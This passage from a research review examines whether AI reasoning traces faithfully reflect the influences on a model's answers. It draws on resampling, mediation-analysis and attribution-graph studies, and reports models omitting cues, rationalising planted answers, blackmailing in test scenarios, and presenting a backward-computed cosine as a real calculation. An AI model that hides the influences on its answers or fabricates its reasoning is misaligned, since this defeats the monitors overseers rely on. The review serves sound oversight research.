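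Macar and colleagues also found that "Wait" appeared 30% less often across their full set of traces when the prompt contained the cue. In DeepSeek's models, this word usually opens a sentence that re-examines an earlier step. The cue therefore seems to affect how often the model re-examines an argument as well as which arguments it writes. In *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning*, a forum post about the same experiments, Paul B, Macar and colleagues (2025) considered whether fewer corrections could explain the whole effect. They found evidence that cues interfere with correction, but none that this interference explains the whole effect. They also trained a classifier on word counts alone, which distinguished cued from uncued traces with 65 to 75% accuracy.

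### A steady climb and a late jump

An invented example shows what the shape of the curve can reveal. Suppose two silent traces on the planets question each have ten sentences and both end on Mercury. The table gives the share of continuations that end on Mercury after each opening:

| Sentences transplanted | Trace with a steady climb | Trace with a late jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 28% | 14% |
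| 4 | 44% | 11% |
| 6 | 60% | 15% |
| 8 | 76% | 13% |
| 9 | 84% | 88% |
| 10 | 92% | 92% |

In the second trace, sentence 9 accounts for nearly all of the cue's effect. A reviewer could go straight to it, and replacing it would probably undo the effect. In the first trace, every sentence adds 8 points, so there is no single sentence to inspect or replace.

How well an experiment can tell these apart depends on the number of continuations sampled at each point in the trace. With 100 per point, the 95% margin of error on the difference between neighbouring points is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / 100), or about ±14 percentage points when the rates are near 50%. A jump of 75 percentage points is easy to detect, but a step of 8 is too small to distinguish from sampling noise. Reducing the margin to 8 percentage points takes about 300 continuations per point, or 3,300 for the eleven points of this short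 trace. Reducing it to 4 takes about 1,200 per point.

The 100 continuations that Macar and colleagues used were therefore enough to rule out large jumps, but too few to reliably distinguish an even climb from several steps of 10 or 15 points with flat stretches in between.

Evidence for gradual influence has to come from individual traces, because the average over traces would rise gradually even if every trace jumped at a single sentence, but at a different place in each. Macar and colleagues plot ten traces separately.

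### How much of the climb comes from the cue

Some of the climb would appear without any cue. In the planets example, 12 of the 100 uncued runs end on Mercury. If an experimenter cut up those 12 traces and continued them in the same way, they too would start at 12% and finish near 100%. The other 88 would fall towards zero, and the average over all 100 would stay at 12%. Writing hᵢ for the chance of Mercury after i sentences without the cue, uncued traces satisfy

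E[hᵢ₊₁ | first i sentences] = hᵢ,

so on average they do not drift at all. A set of traces chosen because they end on Mercury will always drift upwards.

Macar and colleagues chose their traces in this way, and they don't report a comparison with uncued traces that ended on the same wrong answer. A curve averaged over all cued traces, whatever their answers, would isolate the cue's contribution. In the planets example, that average would climb from 12% to 54% if the cue worked entirely through the trace, a total shift of 2.15 in log-odds. Spread over ten sentences, the shift is about 0.2 per sentence, enough to raise a 50% chance to 55%.

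The write-up on the personal website includes a relevant control. Its author transplanted the 14B model's silent traces into two smaller models, then did the same with traces in which the 14B model had reached the right answer without a cue. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the cued traces raised the rate of the cued answer by 63 points, and the correct traces raised the rate of the correct answer by 57. In Qwen3-1.7B, both figures were about 47. Qwen3 mostly did not adopt a trace's answer when it already favoured a different one, whichever of the two was right. The small models were following a finished argument, and whether a cue had prompted that argument made little difference. This is one informal study, and its scoring missed some of Qwen3's answers because of their format, but the control suggests that the height of the curve at the end is weak evidence about the cue.

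Comparing the same words under both prompts gives better evidence that the cue causes part of the climb. Paul B and colleagues report that the sentences that most raise the rate of the cued answer tend to be those whose probability the cue changes most, but they give no figures. The drop in "Wait" also avoids the selection problem, since it comes from all the traces, not only those that ended on the cued answer.

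The transplants show that the text of a silent trace can lead the model to the cued answer when the cue is removed from the prompt. They don't show whether the original run needed that text, because with the professor's remark still in the prompt, the model might have answered Mercury after almost any trace. Settling this requires evidence on how early a model commits to its answer.

### Names on résumés

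Macar and colleagues looked for the same kind of influence without planting a suggestion. They asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job, keeping the résumé the same but changing the name to suggest a Black or White, female or male candidate. Models almost never mention race or gender in such traces. From a larger set, the team kept eight prompts on which the model's answers varied, with yes answers 46.3% of the time on average.

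They generated 500 traces for each résumé and each of the four names, which makes 16,000 in all. Continuing each one 100 times from every sentence would have been far too expensive, so they continued it only once from each sentence and pooled similar sentences. After replacing names and pronouns with neutral words, they sorted the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters by meaning. The effect of a cluster C is the average change in the chance of a yes when the model writes one of its sentences:

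effect(C) = average over sentences sᵢ in C of [ P(yes | trace up to sᵢ) − P(yes | trace up to sᵢ₋₁) ]

Reminders of what was at stake had some of the largest effects. The sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of a yes by as much as 7.5 points, perhaps because an interview is a lower bar than a job. Noting that a candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points on one résumé. Macar and colleagues say that calling a candidate overqualified generally lowered his chances, but their detailed results are more mixed. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the chance of a yes by 2.7 points on one résumé, while "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it slightly on four others.

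They then compared Black female with White male candidates, the pair with the largest difference in earlier work. Sentences that favoured an interview were somewhat more common for the Black female candidates. The correlation between a cluster's effect and how much more often it appeared for them was weak (r = .25, p = .004), accounting for about 6% of the variation between clusters. The number of clusters is uncertain, because the paper gives 32 per résumé when it describes the clustering but 16 in a later regression. The reported p-value fits 16.

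The regression predicted each decision from the candidate's group and from whether each cluster of sentences appeared in the trace. On average, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the effect of race and gender on the decision. The mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

This 77.5% comes from a regression rather than from resampling, so it is weaker evidence than the cluster effects. A regression counts any sentence that correlates with the decision as contributing to it, whether or not the sentence helped cause it. Macar and colleagues give an example. Traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" end in a no 99% of the time, yet the sentence has almost no effect of its own, because the outcome is settled by the time the model writes it. If any of the clusters contained sentences like this, the regression would overstate the reasoning's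 effect on the decision.

### Why replacement sentences should be the model's own

Researchers had long tested traces by editing them, for instance by inserting a sentence of their own and checking whether the answer changed. Macar and colleagues argue that such edits can make the trace look less influential than it is. They distinguish on-policy text, which the model could plausibly have written at that point, from off-policy text, which it would not have.

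To compare off-policy and on-policy insertions, the researchers returned to the blackmail scenario and added a similar one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that might discourage the behaviour, such as expressions of doubt or questions about ethics. They wrote some of the off-policy sentences by hand and took others from a different model's traces or from the same model's traces in another context. For the on-policy version, they had the model continue from the chosen point many times and kept a sentence with the intended meaning.

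The off-policy sentences changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little. The on-policy ones had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour altogether. The difference was smaller in the text right around the insertion, where a language model judged whether the reasoning had ignored the new sentence or changed its plan. The table leaves out a middle category, in which the model acknowledged the sentence but carried on as before:

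| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored / plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored / plan changed | Maths: ignored / plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% / 64.7% | 14.0% / 78.5% | 9.2% / 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% / 64.2% | 25.7% / 70.5% | 24.2% / 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% / 62.0% | 17.8% / 77.8% | 22.5% / 48.6% |
| Resampled on-policy | 11.4% / 67.4% | 7.1% / 87.4% | 32.3% / 55.1% |

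In both decision scenarios, the model ignored on-policy sentences about half as often as handwritten ones. In maths, it ignored on-policy sentences more often than any other kind. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. The advantage of on-policy text may therefore be specific to certain tasks.

In slides for a 2026 talk on the paper, Macar and colleagues attribute the weakness of off-policy edits to error correction, in which the model ignores or overwrites text that doesn't fit. On-policy edits may also have a stronger effect partly because they are more specific. The model's own "However, that's speculative" responds to a particular claim in the sentence before it, whereas a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go anywhere.

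In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found direct signs of error correction in a simpler task. They had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers step by step and changed one digit in the written working. On average, the next result followed the altered digit only 39.3% of the time. When the model could continue freely, it explicitly corrected the mistake in 73.3% of 60 hand-labelled runs. But when they made the change inside the network, in layers 5 to 19, the model mostly followed it. They infer that the early layers detect an inconsistency in the text and that the model then computes the answer by another route. If so, a model might rely on its written steps in normal use but stop doing so when someone edits a step.

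The distinction also applies to transplant resampling, because a cued trace in an uncued prompt is text from another context. Whether it counts as off-policy depends on how strongly the cue affected it. If the cue made each sentence only slightly more likely, the model could have written the same trace without it, and the transplant is close to on-policy. A trace full of arguments that only the cue could have produced would be off-policy, and the model would tend to correct it. The model doesn't backtrack immediately, which suggests that these traces are close to on-policy. Restricting the experiment to silent traces matters for the same reason, since a reference to the professor would make no sense in a prompt that doesn't mention one.

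### "Nudged reasoning" and its critics

While writing a trace, a model repeatedly chooses which fact to recall, how to phrase it and whether to go back over it. A cue shifts the odds of each choice, and Macar and colleagues call the result "nudged reasoning". Paul B and colleagues give the example of a supporting sentence whose probability rises from 5% to 10%. They say they have not systematically tested whether the shifts are typically that small.

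The rival view is that the trace is post-hoc rationalisation, in which the model already has its answer and writes the trace to justify it. Macar and colleagues accept that this is partly true of cued traces, since the cued answer does attract arguments in its favour, but they still regard such traces as real but biased reasoning. One of their reasons is that cues fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time. This is weak support, because a model that usually ignored the professor and occasionally adopted his answer from the start would produce the same statistic.

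On this account, a trace can omit the cue without the model intending to hide it. Paul B and colleagues argue that most sentences in a trace serve a function, such as recording an intermediate result or recalling a fact. Repeating a professor's remark from a short prompt usually does neither, so mentioning it is of little use to the model. They note an exception when the model changes course, and the trace may then continue "Wait, the professor suggested answer B".

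A commenter on the forum objected that much of a trace may have no function, citing the 2023 paper *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In its experiments, which cut traces short or added mistakes to them, the answers depended heavily on the trace in some tasks but hardly at all in others. Those defending the post granted that on a trivial question such as 2 + 2, the trace is probably a by-product of training. But they argued that checking a hunch can be useful even if it changes the answer in only 1 to 10% of similar problems, and the commenter agreed.

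The same commenter asked why models write plausible traces even when the answer doesn't depend on them. The reply was that plausible reasoning is also what works when a problem requires reasoning, and that the habit carries over. The commenter was not fully persuaded, because in unfaithful traces the plausible argument and the productive one differ, and the model follows the plausible one. A third exchange was about the post's suggestion that some training data may teach models to leave things out. The only examples given in response to a request were benchmark tasks, such as defining a word without using it, along with a concession that it was a leap from those to silent traces.

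If the account is right, monitoring a trace is hard because it may contain no false statement. Paul B and colleagues tested this informally by showing silent traces to other models and asking them to find the flaw. A much smaller model never found one. Frontier models of mid-2025 also often accepted the argument, though they easily answered the same questions on their own.

They also think this kind of influence can do only limited harm. To favour a sentence because it serves a hidden aim, a model has to recognise the connection without writing it down. They worry that a model advising a government could tilt many separate decisions this way, but to plan a scheme with many dependent steps, it would need to reason in the trace, where a monitor could read it. This is less reassuring the more a model can work out without writing.

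### Cost and coverage

The evidence on planted cues comes from one 14-billion-parameter model and one kind of cue, a professor's opinion favouring a wrong option. Macar and colleagues chose questions on which the cue had a sizeable effect and hand-picked one trace for each, so we can't tell from their results how common gradual influence is. Duszenko and colleagues identified individual sentences that commit a model to a user's mistake, which suggests that more sudden shifts also occur.

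Running the method more widely would take a lot of compute. The maths traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Continuing a trace of that length 100 times from every sentence takes 14,400 continuations, or about 30 million tokens if each continuation is about as long as the text it replaces. The professor traces are shorter, at 25 sentences each, but 40 of them would take 100,000 continuations, on top of the 200 runs per question needed to find them. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to offline analysis than to live monitoring, and expect that resampling only at well-chosen points would reduce the compute needed.

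The method is also limited by access, because outsiders can't cut a trace that they see only in summary. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a forum post about tests on models from several developers, lists Claude Opus 4.7, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 among the models with this restriction. Only their developers could check whether cues affect these models in the same gradual way.

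## The view that a trace can carry the cue's effect without naming it

If a cue makes some arguments more likely than others, a trace that doesn't mention the cue still contains those arguments, and the cue may affect the answer through them. Zaman and Srivastava use this point to defend such traces against *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which argues that traces can mislead and are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Much of the evidence against traces comes from disclosure rates, but Zaman and Srivastava think that relying on these rates means counting merely incomplete traces as unfaithful.

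The disclosure test can also wrongly pass a trace that cites the professor when his remark made no difference. Zaman and Srivastava worry that training models to pass the test will teach them to mention cues without describing their decisions any better. They argue that omitting the cue words doesn't prove a trace unfaithful, but they don't claim that every trace that omits them is faithful.

Few studies have checked whether disclosure of a cue correlates with its influence. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared the two in 30 traces, measuring the influence of an authority's opinion by copying activations from one run into another. The correlation was 0.006, but the sample was too small and selective to establish whether the two are related.

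Some researchers count completeness as part of faithfulness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a trace complete if the prompt adds little information about the answer once the trace is known. By this definition, a trace that never mentions the cue can be complete if the cue affects the answer only through the trace. So the definition doesn't settle the dispute, which depends on how much of the cue's effect passes through the trace.

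### Sampling more traces

Zaman and Srivastava first tested whether models disclose a cue more often when they get more chances. They used three small non-reasoning models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B), and later added Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B. The questions came from ARC-Easy and OpenbookQA, which cover school science, and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require combining several facts. The two larger models answered only OpenbookQA and StrategyQA questions.

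One cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, and another was an XML tag that gave the answer. The third was a black square beside one option, after four solved examples in which a square marked the right answer. Every cue pointed to an option that the model had not chosen without a cue.

They decided against longer traces, because models may stop early and forcing them to continue may take them outside anything they saw in training. Instead they sampled 128 traces per question and calculated faithful@k, the chance that at least one of k traces ending on the cued answer discloses the cue:

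faithful@k = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of traces that ended on the cued answer, d is the number of those that disclosed the cue, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 5 of 50 traces disclose the professor's influence, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is 0.87.

Under the professor cue, Gemma's faithful@16 averaged close to 0.9, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. At k = 32, Gemma and Llama-3.3-70B exceeded 0.8 on every question set they answered. More sampling made little difference under the tag or squares cue, except for Qwen on both of its sets and Llama-3.2-3B on StrategyQA. Zaman and Srivastava interpret a score that rises with more samples as a sign of incompleteness and a flat score as a sign of real unfaithfulness.

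One objection to faithful@k is that it picks out favourable samples, while a user normally gets one trace, not the best of 16. Zaman and Srivastava can reply that the score mostly stayed low for the tag and the squares, however many traces they sampled, which they take as evidence that the measure can tell the two faults apart. But the score rises whenever a model discloses the cue in some traces and not in others, whatever the reason. A model that concealed the professor's influence nine times out of ten would score as well as one that only lacked space to mention it.

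Errors by the judge also inflate faithful@k. Zaman and Srivastava used GPT-OSS-20B to judge whether a trace disclosed the cue, and compared its verdicts with their own labels for 100 traces. The verdicts matched the labels 80% of the time, but precision was 36% and recall 31%. These figures imply that 16 of the traces disclosed the cue, and that the judge caught 5 of them and wrongly flagged 9 of the other 84, or about 11%. If such errors were random, a model that never disclosed the cue would still have a faithful@16 of about 0.85. They probably aren't random, since the judge is more likely to misread a trace that at least mentions the professor, but that would still raise scores under the professor cue in particular.

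Zaman and Srivastava are less concerned about false positives because they mostly analyze traces that the judge classified as not disclosing the cue. Missed disclosures matter more, since they make up 11 of the 86 traces in that group. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated their comparison with other tests of faithfulness on traces that contained no cue words, and the overall pattern held. This check addresses missed disclosures for those tests but not for faithful@k. GPT-4o was a far more precise judge, at 80%, but missed about as many disclosures.

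### Direct and indirect effects

To measure how much of the cue's effect a silent trace carries, Zaman and Srivastava used causal mediation analysis. Let x be the prompt without the cue and x′ the prompt with it, and let c and c′ be the traces that the model writes after each. If p(prompt, trace) is the probability of the cued answer after a particular prompt and trace, and E is the average over questions, then:

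direct effect = E[p(x′, c) − p(x, c)]

indirect effect = E[p(x, c′) − p(x, c)]

total effect = E[p(x′, c′) − p(x, c)]

To measure the direct effect, the experimenter adds the cue but keeps the trace that the model wrote without it. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter leaves the cue out and inserts the trace that the model wrote when the cue was present.

Suppose the probabilities of Mercury on the planets question are as follows:

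| | Trace written without the cue | Trace written with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the cue | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Prompt with the cue | 0.35 | 0.80 |

The direct effect is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, the indirect effect is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35, and the total effect is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.60. The remaining 0.10 is an interaction, because the professor's remark raises the probability of Mercury by 0.25 with the old trace and by 0.35 with the new one.

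The remainder disappears if the indirect effect is measured with the cue present, as *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) defines it. The indirect effect is then 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45, and adding the direct effect gives the total of 0.70. The trace accounts for 64% of that total, compared with 50% under Zaman and Srivastava's formula, so its share depends on the definition of the indirect effect.

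The interaction also depends on the scale. In log-odds, which Guo and colleagues used to measure a cue's influence, the same four probabilities give a direct effect of 1.58 and an indirect effect of 2.00, which add up almost exactly to the total effect of 3.58. So an interaction in probabilities doesn't necessarily mean that the cue and the trace reinforce each other.

Robins and Greenland proposed this way of dividing an effect in 1992, and Pearl developed it in 2001. If a drug prevents heart attacks partly by lowering blood pressure, its direct effect is what it would do if each patient's blood pressure stayed where it would have been without the drug. Nobody can observe that combination, so medical researchers have to make an assumption about it. With a language model, the experimenter can create the equivalent combination by pasting the old trace after the new prompt.

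*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) had already applied mediation analysis to traces, but it changed the question instead of adding a cue. For example, it replaced "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" with the same question about Neptune. It measured how much accuracy fell when the model received either the altered question or its trace. On grade-school maths, the altered trace lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 56.3 percentage points and the altered question lowered it by 1.0. For GPT-4 the losses were 21.0 and 30.0 points, so the more capable model depended less on its trace. But on StrategyQA the altered trace lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 40.0 points and ChatGPT's by only 15.3.

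A trace about Neptune is wrong for a question about Vulcan, so a model that ignores it may just be correcting a mistake. A trace written under a cue is about the right question, so the substitution is less obvious.

### Results for the three cues

Under the professor cue, the indirect effect of silent traces was above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, with 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero. It was also above zero for Llama-3.3-70B on both of its sets and for Qwen on StrategyQA. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect for Gemma on the two science sets, but smaller for Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA.

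Zaman and Srivastava had no result for Qwen on OpenbookQA under this cue because every trace contained a word related to it. The judge had classified 55 of Qwen's 84 flipped traces on that dataset as not disclosing the cue, even though all 55 must have mentioned the professor in some way. The missing result also suggests that the mediation analysis used only traces without cue words, in which case the judge's errors had little effect on it.

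The direct effect was usually larger under the tag, and the indirect effect was generally larger under the squares. Zaman and Srivastava attribute this to how openly each cue reveals the answer. A model can copy an answer from a tag and then justify it, whereas a subtler mark may influence the reasoning itself. They also found cue words in the model's intermediate layers while it wrote traces that did not mention the cue.

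The squares flipped so few answers that chance is another possible explanation for their effect. On ARC-Easy, the tag changed Gemma's answer to the cued one on 2,282 of 2,376 questions, while the squares did so on only 69. Any change to a prompt can change the trace, and some of the new traces will end on the marked option by chance. On StrategyQA, which has only two options, every changed answer is a flip to the cued one. Such flips would show a large indirect effect and hardly any direct effect, even if the model never learned what the squares meant. Marking random options in the solved examples would help to distinguish the two explanations.

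Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much probability the other options lost. The indirect effect exceeded the direct effect more often on this measure than on the cued answer's gain. They suggest that a cued trace may skip steps that would have supported the model's usual answer. In one example, about fossilised wood in Arizona, the uncued trace considered all four ancient environments offered as answers and chose desert. The cued trace left out glaciers and grasslands and chose forest. However, the two measures can differ only because some probability goes to words that aren't options. Otherwise, the other options' total loss would equal the cued option's gain.

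Qwen's indirect effects under the tag were negative on both question sets. When the researchers placed its cued traces in the uncued prompt, the cued answer was less likely than with its uncued traces. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that in reasoning models the trace may counteract an implicit cue. If so, Qwen followed the tag despite what it had written. The drop can't have been larger than the cued answer's probability with the uncued traces, which was probably small because those traces led to a different option. Still, Qwen is the only reasoning model in the study, so the evidence that silent traces carry a cue's effect comes mostly from non-reasoning models.

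### When the trace states its conclusion

Zaman and Srivastava print traces that don't mention the cue, including one about whether you can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. Without a cue, the model answered no. When the cue was a professor favouring yes, it wrote that the flowing mercury would carry the coin along, and finished with "So, the answer is: A) Yes."

If an experimenter puts this trace into the uncued prompt and asks for a letter, the model will very likely answer A. That answer would be equally likely whether the professor's remark had shaped every step of the argument or the model had adopted the professor's answer before writing the trace and then made up a justification. The closing sentence alone would probably produce a large indirect effect.

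A positive indirect effect therefore shows that the trace affects the model's answer, but not that the reasoning in the trace produced that answer. Even a post-hoc rationalisation can determine the final letter, because the model takes the letter from its own text. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* that traces can change a model's predictions without faithfully reflecting its reasoning.

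The stated conclusion also distorts the direct effect. The old trace about the coin ends "So, the answer is: (B) No", so the cue that a professor favours A has to outweigh a written conclusion for B. This makes the direct effect smaller than it would be if the trace had stopped earlier, while the conclusion in the cued trace makes the indirect effect larger. Both errors make the trace seem to carry more of the influence than it does. The tag's direct effect was usually larger than its indirect effect even so, which makes the direct effect more convincing evidence than the positive indirect effects.

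Deleting the last sentence would help, but it would not always be enough. In the coin trace, the sentence before it already states that the coin will float on the mercury. Transplant resampling does better because it measures the effect of each part of the trace. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) uses it to record how far into a silent trace the cued answer first reaches a probability of 50%. If the answer reached 50% only at the end, the stated conclusion could account for most of the effect.

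### Answers that the model can't reach without a trace

Another approach is to study answers that the model couldn't have chosen in advance. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, call a trace necessary if the model gives the answer less than 1% of the time when it has to respond at once. They then estimate the smallest share of those answers that some item in the prompt must have influenced:

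R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is how often the model gives the answer with the item in the prompt, and p₀ is how often it does so without it. For the professor's remark, p₁ is 54% and p₀ is 12%, so R is 0.78. To score the traces, Bürger and colleagues divide the disclosure rate by R and cap the result at 1. If 10% of the traces that ended on Mercury disclosed the professor's influence, the score would be 0.13. They count only items that raise the rate of the answer by more than 8 percentage points.

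Bürger and colleagues showed that traces from four models in the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families can fail to state what influenced the answer. On a difficult medical diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers for which the trace was necessary, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never stated either influence. The models could hardly ever give these answers without a trace, so they can't have chosen them first and then used the trace to justify them.

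Even if the answer depends on the trace, the cue's influence may have bypassed it. A model might need to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, but account for the patient's age in a single step as it gives the diagnosis. Age might instead bias the whole calculation slightly, as in the account by Macar and colleagues. Bürger and colleagues extended their measure to influences that can't enter separately from the trace, and found that the traces often omitted these too. They expect traces to become reliable only when a model has to devote many consecutive steps to the influence itself.

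For anyone using a trace to find out what influenced an answer, an omitted influence is a failure even if everything in the trace is accurate. A doctor who wants to know whether the patient's sex affected a diagnosis can't learn this from a trace that doesn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava give a reason not to call such a trace false, but that doesn't make it more useful for detecting the influence.

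### Mismatched prompts and selected traces

Measuring the direct effect requires an input that the model might seldom produce itself, in which the professor's remark is followed by a trace that argues for Venus and never mentions him. Macar and colleagues found that sentences a model wouldn't have written at that point can have much less effect than its own, so the model may not treat the old trace as it would treat a new one. The size of the problem depends on the cue. In the planets example, the model resists the professor in 46 of 100 cued runs, so an argument for Venus isn't unusual. Under the tag, Gemma failed to give the cued answer on only 4% of the ARC-Easy questions, so its old traces would be far more unusual there.

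*Faithfulness as Information Flow* uses attention masks instead of swapping text. The masks prevent a model from attending to chosen parts of its input, so the paper can compare answers based on the trace with answers based on the prompt alone. But a model may also behave unusually when part of its input is hidden.

Even with a clean swap, the direct effect includes every way the cue can influence the answer except through changes to the trace's words. Some of that influence can still pass through the trace. When a model reads an old trace after a cued prompt, it processes every word with the cue in its context, so the activations at those words can carry the professor's choice to the answer.

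Analyzing only silent traces introduces a further bias, because adding the cue partly determines whether a trace mentions it. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) studies a related problem in tests that edit a reasoning step and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Some researchers apply these tests only to questions the model answered correctly. The resulting score differs from the score for all questions by the covariance between passing the test and answering correctly, divided by the share of correct answers. For GLM-5.3 on 1,000 arithmetic tasks, restricting the test in this way raised the score by 7.4 percentage points.

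The same formula applies when only silent traces are selected. Suppose 60% of flipped runs have silent traces, with an average indirect effect of 0.5, and the other 40% average 0.2. The average over all flipped runs is 0.38, so using only the silent traces overstates it by 0.12. Real traces could differ in this direction if models tend to cite the professor when they can't find a good argument for his answer, since the silent traces would then contain the more persuasive arguments. Including the other traces wouldn't be a clean fix, because they cite a professor whom the uncued prompt doesn't mention.

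### Reasons inserted into the trace

Experimenters avoid this selection problem if they write part of the trace themselves. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three reasoning models for 50 ranked lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each list, they chose an item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein. Then they inserted a sentence into the trace telling the model to omit it, with either an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name). They generated 100 answers for each list, model and condition. Afterwards they asked the model why it had not mentioned the item, and counted a reply as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason as the model's own.

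| Model | Item included: no insertion | Item included: extreme reason | Item included: plausible reason | Extreme reason disclosed | Plausible reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The models included Einstein in nearly every ordinary run, so they can't have decided to omit him before the insertion. The text of a trace can therefore overturn the answer a model would otherwise give. But the inserted text is an instruction, and the extreme version ends with "NO Einstein". It is more like the stated conclusion at the end of the coin trace than an argument about sunrises. The experiment shows how strongly models follow a decision written in their trace, which is also why a trace that states its conclusion has a large indirect effect.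 When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten doubts that left the decision open, the rate of blackmail changed very little.

The model's response also depended on where the text appeared. In a case study, Hao and colleagues found that the model attributed the omission to the user when they put the same instruction in the user's message, but continued as though the decision were its own when they put it in the trace.

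The low disclosure rates come from the models' replies to a later question; the inserted reason was visible in the traces. Hao and colleagues report asking that question after all 30,000 runs with an insertion, which would include runs where the item was still on the list, so the rates may be too low, especially for DeepSeek-R1. As a control, they inserted a sound reason for leaving out an item that didn't belong, such as Newton, who lived centuries too early. The models gave that reason more than 95% of the time, so the judge can recognise disclosure. But a model can give Newton's dates without consulting its trace, so the control doesn't test whether it can report a reason found only there.

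## The view that cue use must be traced through the network's computation

Swapping traces between prompts measures how much of a cue's effect passes through the written words, but it doesn't show how the network got from, say, a professor's remark to those words. Probes read the network's activations, but finding information there doesn't show that the model used it. Mirtaheri and Belkin could recover the cued option even from runs in which the model resisted the cue. Some researchers therefore try to trace the effect from the cue's tokens through the layers to the answer, then interrupt it to check that the answer changes.

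*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) applies this distinction to practical constraints, testing separately whether the activations encode a constraint and whether that information feeds into the decision. In the last test, the experimenters copy an activation from a prompt that spells out the constraint into one where it applies. The copy must raise the log-odds of the right answer against a tempting shortcut by more than 1, which multiplies the odds by at least 2.7. It must also have little effect on a matching prompt without the constraint, because otherwise the activation might favour one answer everywhere.

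### How an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph is a map of the computation behind a single output token. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They built them in five steps:

1. They replaced the model's neurons, which are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. A second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, imitates them with 30 million features. Only a few features are active on any input, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas.
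2. They added error nodes to make up the difference between the imitation and the original on the prompt in question. They also copied the original model's attention patterns, which set how much each token position draws on each earlier one, and held them fixed.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. The contribution is the feature's activation times the weight of its link to the target, A = a × w. A feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6 contributes 1.2.
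4. They removed the features and links that contributed little, and grouped features with related meanings by hand.
5. They suppressed groups of features in the original model and checked whether later features and the output changed as the graph predicted.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas ones, and swapping the Texas features for California ones made the model answer Sacramento.

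The fifth step matters because the graph describes the imitation, which may work differently from the model. But some of these checks can't fail, because Lindsey and colleagues held activations fixed up to a chosen layer, and effects before that layer agree with the graph by construction. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

### A cosine worked out backwards

In one case, the model had to multiply cos(23423) by 5, but it can't calculate that cosine without a tool. The cue was the user's claim to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine, as if it had calculated it. The true value is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, so 0.8 would not look odd to a reader.

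The graph for this step starts from the user's 4 and the 5 that the model would multiply by next. These feed into features for dividing by 5, then features for 4 / 5 = 0.8, and finally features that promote the digit 8. So the model calculated the cosine value that would produce the user's answer.

Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the user's suggested answer, the model consistently wrote a trace that ended on the new answer. When the problem needed the square root of 0.64 instead, the graph contained a real calculation from the square root of 64, and the model got 8 whatever the user suggested. When the model was given the cosine problem without a suggested answer, it wrote that it had used a calculator. The graph for that case contained no sign of a calculation, though the team can't rule out that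 their method missed one.

The cosine case complicates Zaman and Srivastava's defence of traces that omit a cue. The cue's effect passes through the trace, because 0.8 leads to the final answer of 4, so mediation analysis would probably show a large indirect effect. But the trace also presents 0.8 as the result of a calculation that the model never did, which is worse than omitting the cue.

### What the graphs leave out

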